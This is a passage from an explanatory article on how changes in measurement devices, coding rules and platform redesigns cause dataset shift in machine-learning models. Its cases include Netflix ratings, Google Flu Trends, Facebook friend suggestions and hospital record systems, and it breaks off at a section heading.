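# How Changes in Recording Devices, Coding Rules and Platform Policies Become Learned Behaviour in Machine-Learning Models

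## Recording processes, and how a change in one reaches a model

Machine-learning models learn statistical patterns from data, and most of that data began as working records. Hospitals write notes and diagnosis codes to treat patients and send bills. Social platforms log ratings and deletions as they run their services, and web crawlers copy whatever pages they can reach. Each of these bodies is a data-generating institution, whose equipment, rules or staff determine what enters the record, how it is labelled and what stays there. When an institution buys a new scanner, adopts a new coding manual or rewrites a policy, a model trained on the earlier records may already have learned properties of the old scanner or manual as if they were facts about patients, language or people.

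Dataset shift is statisticians' term for any mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It can result from a world change or a process shift. A world change is a change in the things recorded, such as a real rise in a disease. A process shift is a change in how an institution records, selects or labels things, whether or not the things themselves changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a world change at the University of Michigan Hospital, which switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patient population and with it the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. If the hospital had instead bought thermometers that read half a degree high, the alarm might have misfired in much the same way without any change in the patients.

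Changes in care are not always easy to separate from changes in measurement. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, distinguishes changes in the population, in care and in measurement, and classes a new laboratory test as a change in care. But a new test also produces new records, so it could equally be classed as a change in measurement.

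### The record and the thing recorded

*Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* says that health-record data represent "our observation and actions on the patient". Staff tend to collect these data when people are ill, so the existence of a blood result carries information, whatever its value. One of the 21 experts interviewed for *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) called a good part of their own datasets a "by-product" of care.

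Some notation helps to keep the patient and the file apart. Let x stand for the true state of a person or thing, and y for the fact that a model should predict, for instance whether the person has a disease. The institution's files hold neither. They hold

x' = g_t(x) and y' = h_t(y), for those cases where s_t = 1.

Here g_t is the measuring process, h_t is the labelling rule, and s_t is the selection rule, which equals 1 for a case that enters the dataset and 0 for one that does not. The subscript t marks the regime, a period in which equipment and rules do not change. A model fitted under one regime estimates P(y' given x') among the cases selected under that regime. If g, h or s then changes, the estimate can become wrong even if every x and y stays the same.

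This is a simplification, because real measurement is noisy and a labelling rule often depends on x as well as y, as when coders miss a disease more often in the young. Labels can also depend on the record itself. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of radiologists outlining a brain tumour on a scan. The outline depends on the image's resolution and contrast, so a new scanner can change the labels even if the labelling rule stays the same.

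### Changed features, changed labels, changed selection

Suppose a laboratory switches its glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A patient at 180 now appears in the file as 10, which a model fitted to the old units will treat as dangerously low. Only g_t has changed, and multiplying by 18 restores the old values. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses the term measurement shift for cases like this, where recovering the old features is enough to recover performance. Its method handles changes that can't be written as a conversion factor. It stores a compact summary of the features that a neural network extracted from the original data, then adjusts the network on new, unlabelled data until the new features have the same distribution. This assumes that the mix of cases stays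 similar. If a new scanner is in a hospital with sicker patients, forcing the distributions to match would erase a real difference between the patients.

Labels can change while every measurement stays the same. One of the Healthsheet interviewees asked whether a heart attack in a given dataset means a blood test or a set of symptoms, and the answer determines who counts as a case. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out that COVID-19 had no dedicated code in the international disease classification until April 2020, so hospitals filed earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. Reimbursement can also change labels. Finlayson and colleagues list a rise in documented sepsis after payers began to reimburse it differently from other causes of death. Such changes usually have no conversion factor. Castro and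 colleagues see no clear remedy without knowing how the rule changed, and think that staff may have to relabel at least part of the data.

Selection is the hardest of these changes to see, because the cases that would reveal it are missing. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) simulate predicting a tumour's volume from a CT scan whose brightness is the sum of tumour volume, dose of contrast agent and noise. Discarding images at random does not affect the learned relation. Discarding them for their appearance changes the mix of images, but a given image still implies the same tumour volume, so the relation holds. If patients with a low dose drop out more often, however, those who remain have received more contrast agent on average, so at any given brightness their tumours are smaller on average than those of all patients.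 A model fitted to them will underestimate tumour volume in everyone else, and more data from the same source will not correct the error.

### Names for the shifts

Machine-learning researchers mostly classify shifts by which probability distribution moves. The four basic types, in the definitions that Butler and colleagues use, are these:

| Type | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
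| Covariate shift | P(x') | P(y' given x') |
| Concept shift | P(y' given x') | P(x') |
| Label shift | P(y') | P(x' given y') |
| Anti-causal feature shift | P(x' given y') | P(y') |

Label shift means that one class becomes more common while the cases within each class look the same as before, as when flu season arrives. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it prior probability shift, and in medical imaging it is called prevalence shift. The name "label shift" is unfortunate because it suggests that the labelling rule has changed. A new labelling rule normally produces concept shift, in which the same patient with the same measurements now gets a different label.

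A changed measurement is usually not covariate shift either, because P(y' given x') changes as well as P(x'). In the glucose example, a recorded 10 used to mean an emergency and now means a raised reading. Butler and colleagues open with an example of this confusion, set in an invented hospital. Investigators find that a sepsis model's inputs have a different distribution from the training data, so they reweight the training cases to match. This barely helps, because the hospital has different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient. Reweighting assumes that a given number still means the same thing. The hospital needed to calibrate the instruments against each other instead.

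Butler and colleagues also say that joint shifts, where several of these distributions move together, are "more common than not in healthcare". They give no count, but revising a single formula can cause such a shift. Laboratories use an equation to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and in 2021 a working group led by two American kidney associations recommended a version without the old adjustment for race. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, a study of patient data from 2009 to 2018, kept the 2009 equation for its main analysis because doctors at the time had used it to make their decisions. The study warns that the new equation may move patients between disease stages and change who belongs in the cohort. One formula can therefore change an input to the model, the recorded stage of disease and which patients are eligible for the dataset.

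Removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function affects some patient groups more than others, so a check on overall averages could miss the change. In a multiethnic European cohort, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found little effect on the detection of kidney disease overall, but a higher recorded prevalence among participants of African descent. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that a race-neutral calculation reclassified one in three Black patients at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group.

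### AUROC, calibration and thresholds

Whether a shift looks harmful depends on the metric. The most common one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUROC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even the woman at highest risk would then score too low for advanced surgery to be recommended.

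This division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies later observed. The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of recorded events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means that the model predicts fewer events than were recorded.

A decision threshold is the score at which somebody acts. Clinicians often use 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. This is true only while the scores match the actual risk. If scores fall to half the true risk, a 10% threshold is equivalent to a 20% one, and surgeons in effect accept up to four unnecessary operations for each necessary one, although nobody decided to make that change. Recalibration means adjusting the scores or the threshold to new data without retraining the model.

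### A worked example: the coding rule changes

In an invented hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a certain disease, both this year and next, and no healthy patient gets the diagnosis code. Coders record 50 of the 100 true cases under the old rule and 90 under a new one, so recorded prevalence rises from 5% to 9%. A model fitted and perfectly calibrated to the old records predicts 50 coded cases in the next 1,000 patients, but the hospital records 90. The observed-to-expected ratio is 90/50, so the model underpredicts the recorded label by a factor of 1.8, although the true prevalence of the disease has not changed.

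As *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, if every true case has the same chance c of getting the code, the probability of a recorded diagnosis is c times the probability of the disease. The rule raised c from 0.5 to 0.9, so multiplying every old score by 1.8 fully corrects the model for each patient, not just on average.

A team that monitored only the AUROC would see a slight improvement in the month when the predictions became badly wrong. Suppose the model separates truly ill from truly healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.85. Measured against the old records, its AUROC is about 0.83, because some patients recorded as negative are really ill. Under the new rule, fewer of the recorded negatives are ill, so the measured AUROC rises to about 0.85.

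Correcting for the wrong type of shift also produces wrong scores. The rise in recorded prevalence looks like label shift, and the standard correction for label shift reweights cases by the ratio of new to old class frequencies. This would change an old score of 40% to about 56%, but the correct score is 72%. The correction fails because the mix of patients recorded as negative has changed. Out of every 1,000 patients overall, that group used to include 50 who were ill and now includes 10.

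Real coders are unlikely to improve equally for all kinds of case. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for such partly labelled data, replaces the constant c with a function e(x), the chance that a true case with features x gets its label. Suppose that half of the true cases are old people and half are young, and that the new rule labels all of the old and 80% of the young. The average is still 90%, but the right factor is 2.0 for the old and 1.6 for the young. A uniform factor of 1.8 therefore makes scores 10% too low for the old and 12.5% too high for the young.

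The records alone may not show which kind of change took place. Recorded prevalence would also have reached 9% under the old rule if the share of patients with the disease had risen from 10% to 18%. In that case, more patients' measurements would also have shown signs of illness, and statistical tests on x' might detect this.

### A worked example: the scanner is replaced

Suppose a hospital has two scanners. The old one images 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are ill, and the new one images 1,000, of whom 50 are ill, perhaps because the old scanner is next to the emergency ward. A model trained on these images that detects only which scanner made each one will assign a 40% probability of illness to every patient scanned on the old machine and 5% to every patient scanned on the new one.

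There are 450 ill and 1,550 healthy patients, which makes 697,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. In 380,000 pairs, the ill patient was scanned on the old scanner and the healthy one on the new, and the model ranks them correctly. In 30,000 pairs, the scanners are reversed and the model ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 287,500 pairs, both patients were scanned on the same scanner, so the model ties them and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (380,000 + 143,750)/697,500, or about 0.75, which is a respectable score for a model that uses no medical information.

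The scanner is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. Once the hospital retires the old machine and scans the same 2,000 patients on the new one, the model gives every patient a score of 5% and the AUROC drops to 0.5. The scores add up to 100 expected cases, but 450 patients are ill. Recalibration can raise every score to 22.5%, which corrects the average but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. In the coding example, multiplying the scores was enough because the ranking of patients was still intact. This model ranked patients only by scanner, so it will have to be retrained on something else.

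In practice, an image model would use both traces of the scanner and real signs of disease, as a hip-fracture model on Finlayson and colleagues' list seems to have done, so its AUROC would fall less than the invented model's. Testing the invented model on patients from the same scanner would have revealed the artifact before the switch, because its AUROC among them was 0.5 from the start.

### Models that break and models that reproduce an old process

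A model breaks when the recording process changes and the model performs worse on the new records. A model reproduces an old process when it keeps giving the answers that process would have given. Both happen because a trained model stays fixed while the institution changes, and one model can do both. In the coding example, the scores fail against the new rule because they still follow the old one. But either outcome can occur without the other, and showing each requires different evidence.

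The glucose model breaks without reproducing either recording rule, since its output after the change of units is wrong under both. A break can be shown by comparing performance before and after the change, but showing reproduction requires knowing what the old and new rules each prescribe and checking which one the output follows. Performance figures alone may not reveal reproduction. Castro and colleagues observe that a model trained on radiologists' tumour outlines will learn "to replicate this particular manual annotation process" and not the underlying anatomy. That model would do very well on a test set outlined by the same radiologists.

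Language models offer the clearest current examples of reproduction, because they are trained on text written under many successive rules. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, put eight scenarios to four commercial models and reported that the models repeated race-based medical claims. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from clinical guidelines that a medical body had revised. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05%, and the two wrong answers 2.87% between them. If its errors were random guesses, it would have chosen the outdated answer half as often as the two wrong ones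 combined, but it chose it about five times as often. Part of that difference may be because a former guideline is a more convincing answer than an invented one. When Guan and colleagues asked for the recommendation of an earlier year, the models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate as they were for current recommendations.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on 630 patient scenarios from topics that a clinical reference work had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Web search raised adherence to the updated advice by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 on their general benchmark. This difference would be expected if the models' stored knowledge is out of date. Even with web search, adherence was much lower than when the models were given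 the guideline itself.

However, a clinical guideline is an imperfect stand-in for a recording process. Many revisions follow new trials or new drugs, and a model that then repeats the old advice is reproducing outdated medicine rather than an outdated way of recording. A revision that moves a diagnostic threshold is the closest match, because it changes who gets the label without any change in the patients.

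## Platform redesigns in early rating, search and friendship data, 2004 to 2016

Early in 2004, the average rating Netflix customers gave films jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, later released over 100 million dated ratings from about half a million customers for a public contest to improve its recommendations. The ratings ran from late 1999 to the end of 2005, so contestants who used all of them trained their models on data from before and after the jump.

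### Three explanations for the Netflix jump

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, considered three hypotheses. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films they would like. It might also have changed the words beside the stars. Five stars meant "loved it" when Koren was writing, and Koren guessed that it had once meant something like "superb movie", a harder standard to meet. Finally, the newcomers who made up most of the dataset might have had less refined taste than the early adopters.

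Koren tested whether an influx of generous new users had caused the jump in ratings. He looked only at customers who had rated films before 2003 and found a strong jump in their ratings too, so new users could not explain it.

To compare the other two explanations, Koren split a fitted model's predictions into two parts. The interaction part measures how well a film suits a particular user's taste, and the baseline part covers everything else, such as how generous a user is and how well liked a film is overall. Better matching should raise the interaction part, while a new meaning for the stars should raise the baseline. The interaction part began a steady climb in early 2004, and the baseline made a single, smaller jump at about the same time. Koren concluded that matching had improved but that something else had also shifted the rating scale, and that identifying it might require outside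 information.

Nobody has confirmed the change of wording. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a statistical review of the same data, says that the cause of the rise "is not known". Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, searched for a public record of a change to the site and found none, and Netflix did not reply to their request for information. Another possible cause is the introduction of profiles for family members, which *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization (Part One, from 1998 to 2006)* dates to 2004. Separate profiles could plausibly have changed how people rated.

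Evidence from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the research group GroupLens, counts slightly against the wording hypothesis. The site used to show a legend explaining what each rating meant. According to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), broad trends in the ratings did not change when the site removed it. GroupLens also found a "surprisingly consistent" distribution of ratings over 17 years, even though the site had introduced half stars and replaced a drop-down menu with clickable stars. But removing a legend may affect ratings differently from rewriting one, and long-standing users may have remembered the old meanings.

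### How Koren's model absorbed the jump

Koren's model did not need to know the cause. Its baseline prediction for user u, film i and day t is

b_ui(t) = μ + b_u + α_u·dev_u(t) + b_u,t + b_i + b_i,Bin(t).

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how far user u's ratings usually are above or below μ, and b_i is the same for film i. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe, a critical user, gives 0.3 less than the average user, so the baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9.

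The remaining terms let these tendencies change over time. The function dev_u(t) is the number of days between day t and the mean date of the user's ratings, raised to the power 0.4 and made negative if t is earlier than the mean. Its coefficient, α_u, captures gradual drift in the user's generosity. The term b_u,t is a correction for one user on one day. For films, Koren divided the six years into 30 bins of roughly ten weeks and gave each film a separate correction, b_i,Bin(t), in each bin.

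None of these terms represents the effect of the Netflix site itself. Since μ is constant, a site change that raised everybody's ratings by a tenth of a star could enter the baseline only as many small changes in the user and film terms. It would then look as if films had become better liked, or customers more generous, all at about the same time. The predictions could still be accurate, because they depend only on the sum of the terms. But anyone who read the individual terms as facts about taste would be attributing an effect of the website to its customers or films.

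The extra terms improved accuracy, which Koren measured by root mean squared error. This error is in stars and penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. The baseline without time effects had an error of 0.9799 on the contest's test set. Film bins reduced it to 0.9771, gradual user drift to 0.9731, and daily user corrections to 0.9605. Most of the gain therefore came from users' day-to-day changes, and the figures do not separate out the part due to the 2004 jump. Koren also tried giving less weight to older ratings, but predictions were best when he did not. The old ratings still held information about which films appeal to the same people. Charles Elkan, a judge of the contest, told Communications of the ACM that Koren's paper was the first to do a good job of modelling such effects mathematically.

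The jump also distorted a second pattern in the data. Films tend to get higher ratings as they age, which might mean that older films are better or that people choose old films more carefully. Koren measured a film's age from its first rating in the dataset, so a film could reach an age of 1,500 days only after the jump, which came about 1,500 days into the data. The baseline part of the ratings rose with age only between the ages of 1,000 and 1,500 days. Among older films, which accounted for about 44% of the ratings, the baseline stopped rising while the interaction part continued to climb. Koren took this as support for the explanation that people choose old films more carefully. Without that check, researchers could have mistaken the jump for evidence that older films are better.

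### Measuring a jump with regression discontinuity

Malik and Pfeffer wanted to know how large such platform effects are. A company can find out by showing two designs to randomly chosen groups of users, but outsiders usually have only the public data. They used regression discontinuity, a method from economics for cases where a treatment begins at a sharp cutoff. Its basic equation is

Y_i = β0 + β1·x_i + β2·1(x_i > c) + β3·x_i·1(x_i > c) + ε_i.

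In this application, x is the date, c is the date of the change and Y is the outcome, such as the average rating that day. The term 1(x_i > c) equals 1 after the cutoff and 0 before it, so the equation fits a separate straight line to each side, and the two lines can differ in height and slope. The estimated effect is the gap between the lines at c, which equals β2 if dates are counted from the cutoff. There is no break if β2 and β3 are both zero.

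This gap measures the effect of a redesign only if the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. Malik and Pfeffer also assume that the timing of the change was effectively random, so the days just before it are comparable to those just after. A second event on the same date would violate the first assumption, and the gap would then combine the effects of both.

Malik and Pfeffer (2016) placed the break in the Netflix ratings on or around 12 March 2004. Straight lines fitted the ratings badly, and even seventh-order polynomials left structure unexplained, so they fitted smooth curves to the median and to the range holding the middle 90% of values. At the cutoff, the ranges on the two sides did not overlap. Of all the other days they tried as cutoffs, only 10, 11 and 13 March gave the same result. They suggest this is probably noise, though Netflix might also have introduced the change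 gradually.

The Facebook data came from a crawl of the New Orleans regional network, which had reached an estimated 52% of its users. Here the cause was known. On 26 March 2008, Facebook introduced "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new contacts, largely friends of friends. The estimates depend on the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight of a day falls with its distance from the cutoff:

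| Bandwidth (days) | Rise in Netflix rating (stars) | Extra Facebook ties per day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.118 | 319 |
| 50 | 0.126 | 278 |
| 75 | 0.124 | 228 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 201 |

The Netflix estimates vary little with bandwidth. They are about 3% of the distance between one star and five, smaller than the rise of 0.2 that Koren describes, perhaps because his figure also includes some of the gradual climb. The Facebook estimates vary more. Users had been adding an average of 314 ties a day, so the narrowest bandwidth implies that the feature doubled the rate, and the widest implies a rise of 64%. Malik and Pfeffer write that it "nearly doubled".

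The feature also changed which ties people formed. A new tie between friends of friends completes at least one triangle, a group of three people who are all connected to each other. Before the change, each new tie created about 6.03 triangles. Malik and Pfeffer estimate that the feature added 3.85 per tie, a rise of 63.8%.

It is less clear whether people in New Orleans made more friends or Facebook recorded more of the friendships they already had. An earlier analysis by Zignani and colleagues, which Malik and Pfeffer cite, found that 60% of the increase consisted of ties that could have formed more than six months before. That would fit a change in recording, with people adding old acquaintances. But once two people accept a suggestion, they see each other's posts and may become closer, so the feature can also change friendships. Either way, a model trained on the later data to predict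 new friendships would partly learn Facebook's rule for suggesting them.

Malik and Pfeffer had doubts about applying the method to time series. Its standard uses do not involve time, and it treats observations as independent, whereas one day's average usually resembles the previous day's. A hundred days therefore contain less information than a hundred independent observations, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Time-series models partly handle this by differencing, or analysing day-to-day changes, but differencing destroys the jump Malik and Pfeffer wanted to measure. They tried several alternatives, including Gaussian processes, but none clearly solved the problem.

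Choosing the bandwidth was also difficult. Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing it, selected six days for Netflix, but at that bandwidth the method found many breaks that were presumably false. Very wide bandwidths had the same problem, so the researchers reported only the range that had avoided it. Because they had first located the Netflix date by looking at graphs of the same data, their test did not independently confirm it. The Netflix result is good evidence of a sudden jump of about 0.12 stars, but it adds nothing to Koren's evidence about the cause.

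### How Google Flu Trends worked

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate how many people had flu. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that involve influenza-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat), but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google hoped to estimate this share within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, began with the 50 million most common searches in the United States. They tested how well each search, on its own, tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions, and ranked the searches by their average correlation. Adding up the top 45 gave the best results on data held out from the fitting. Searches related to high-school basketball came close to the cutoff because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The final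 model was

logit(I(t)) = α·logit(Q(t)) + ε, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

I(t) is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q(t) is the share of all searches that match one of the 45 chosen queries, and α is a single coefficient fitted to 1,152 points, 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. On 42 later weeks per region, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The formula assumes that a given share of flu searches always corresponds to the same amount of illness. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that this assumption could fail if healthy people began searching because they were worried.

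Google Flu Trends first failed seriously in spring 2009, when it underestimated illness from a new H1N1 flu virus that spread outside the usual season and mostly among younger people. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculate that the model detected only about 3% of the excess illness in national surveillance. The failure was largely due to a change in the world, since the epidemic was unlike those in the training data. Google rebuilt the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic, as Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*.

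The rebuilt model later erred in the other direction, overestimating flu. In the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for influenza-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

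In both failures, the estimates rose and fell at the right times but by the wrong amounts, so a high correlation with national surveillance hid the errors. Olson and colleagues reported a squared correlation of 0.91 during the 2009 wave that the estimates missed and 0.90 during the 2012–13 season that they exaggerated. An AUROC can similarly stay high when a model loses calibration.

### News coverage or a changed search page

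Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which they argued led worried people to search for flu (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013, *Google Disease Trends*). They had seen something similar in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's search queries as an example and searches for that query rose immediately. The system had a filter for such spikes, but Google had designed it for surges lasting three to seven days, and the 2012–13 surge lasted all season.

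Lazer and colleagues attribute the errors at least partly to changes in Google's search product. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. If someone searched for general information about flu and then clicked on a suggested search for treatments, one illness could produce two flu searches. Q(t) and the estimate would then rise without any increase in illness. The group also found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

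A new search page changes g_t, the measuring process introduced earlier. If the news explanation is right, Google recorded searches as accurately as before, but more of the people searching were healthy.

Lazer and colleagues call the evidence for the news explanation "tenuous". In the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy coverage, the estimate was already 64.7% above the CDC's figure. This error attracted less notice because there was little flu that winter, which made it small in percentage points. They also doubt that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of bird flu in 2005–06 or swine flu in 2009, when the rebuilt model had done relatively well. The model's training data weakens that comparison. According to Olson and colleagues, Google fitted the rebuilt model to data from September 2003 to September 2009, which included the bird-flu scare and the first months of swine flu. Autumn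 2009 is a fairer test, because flu was in the news and the model was running on new data. Its estimates then were about a quarter too low.

The evidence that the search page caused the errors also has gaps. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so some change would have come shortly before the errors whenever they began. Lazer and colleagues could not undo one change and measure the difference. The two causes could also have worked together, if fear led readers to make a first search and the new page prompted a second.

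Copeland and colleagues retrained the old model on data from 2003 to 2012, which lowered its estimate for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%. This would be expected if the relation between searches and illness had already shifted before that winter, but it does not show why it shifted. Google's eventual repair doesn't show why either, because it both damped searches during heavy news coverage and adopted a new statistical method. In the following season, the estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% above the CDC's.

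Outsiders could not go much further, because Google never released its measure of news coverage or disclosed the 45 searches, which it feared publicity would distort. The published estimates were also an unreliable record. Lazer and colleagues discovered that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results held those of the 2008 model, and could confirm this only from an old copy of the site in the Internet Archive. Google could perhaps have used its own logs to separate the effects of news coverage and the search page, for instance by distinguishing searches that people typed from suggestions that they clicked. On the public evidence, the errors of 2011–12 make it unlikely that news coverage was the sole cause, and the contribution of the search page remains plausible but unmeasured.

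As with Netflix, researchers could correct the error without explaining it. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, trained a model to adjust each estimate using recent estimates and recent CDC figures. For 2012–13, this cut the mean squared error from 5.75 to 0.62. They also point out that the CDC's first figures for a week are incomplete and later revised, so the standard used to judge Flu Trends also changed. Their correction requires ongoing counts of doctor visits. Google had already ended Flu Trends in 2015.

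### Reading the platform in the data

Before 2016, the worry that social-media data might reflect a platform's design as much as its users' behaviour was mostly theoretical, and analysts tended to treat sudden breaks in the data as nuisances to remove. Malik and Pfeffer used the breaks as evidence, since a jump on the known date of a redesign shows how much of the recorded behaviour depends on the design. They also noticed a sudden drop in their collection of geotagged American tweets on 18 September 2014, the day Twitter released a new iPhone profile design, but they did not test whether the redesign had caused it.

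On this reading, a platform dataset's documentation should include a history of the interface. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* asks whether measurement techniques are "consistent across time and data sources", and its entry for MovieLens records which version introduced half stars and which removed the legend. With such a log for Netflix, Koren could have checked whether the labels on the stars changed in March 2004. A full log would also have to include moderation rules, since they determine which posts remain available to collect.

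## Hospital record systems and diagnosis codes, 2008 to 2026

Hospitals change their software and forms, as websites do, but they also decide who gets tested and treated, and a model can learn those decisions too. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was really in the data, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost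 the treatment that had lowered their risk.

### Care practice in hospital records

This could happen even if every record was correct. The project needed an estimate of how dangerous pneumonia is for someone who stays at home, but the data showed how often patients died under the care they received.

On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change its sign. They could probably have repaired the neural network as well, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody had thought to look for, such as one involving pregnant women, if they also received more aggressive care.

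Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a model made up of separate curves, one for each risk factor and a few for pairs of factors. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. The model showed the asthma pattern again and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect has the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw any of the curves, but this may not remove the whole pattern, because other inputs, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information as asthma.

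The pneumonia data also contain a recording artifact. The recorded heart rate is 0 for 91% of patients, because the dataset uses 0 for anything staff did not measure or assumed to be normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Most patients also have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, and the model gives these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors rarely order the test for someone who looks well. If a hospital then installed monitors that stored every reading, a healthy pulse of 80 would fall in a range where the model had never seen a patient.

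Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how common such signals are. They checked how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered had a statistically significant association with survival, regardless of the result. The timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 tests where they compared the two.

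Hospital routine probably explains much of this. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), staff collect most blood and urine samples early in the morning so the results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later. A sample taken at another time is more likely to come from a patient somebody was worried about. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often. Researchers had first attributed the rhythm to the body's control of glucose.

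These signals are useful because an experienced doctor's worry may reflect information that isn't recorded anywhere else in the file. They stop being useful when the hospital changes the reasons for ordering a test. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors order a lactate test for the 100 of every 1,000 patients who worry them. Of those 100 patients, 30 die, as do 18 of the other 900. A model whose only input is whether someone ordered the test will predict a 30% risk of death for the first group and 2% for the second, with an AUROC of about 0.78. If the hospital then makes the test routine for everyone, the model will predict 300 deaths per 1,000 patients when there are still 48, and its AUROC will fall to 0.5.

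Even without such a change, a high AUROC can give the wrong idea of what a model is good for. Epic, an American vendor of hospital record systems, sells a model meant to warn of sepsis. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, while an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a further evaluation of the early model. Its AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 0.47, no better than guessing, after the evaluators left out predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. At least in that evaluation, the model seems to have been useful mainly once doctors had begun to act.

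Leaving out predictions also changes which patients remain, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 only roughly measures how much the model depended on doctors' judgement. The drop was smaller for an updated Epic model, whose AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 in the ordinary evaluation and 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluators stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Doctors may suspect sepsis before they order anything, so the inputs could still reflect some of their judgement, but the updated model clearly depends much less on those orders.

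Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from data leakage, in which a model uses information that would not have been available at the time of prediction, such as a discharge code written a week later. A lactate order is already in the record at that time, so a check for leakage will not detect a problem. They also cite work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and care-team activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to published results for models that used the full record.

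### The switch from CareVue to MetaVision

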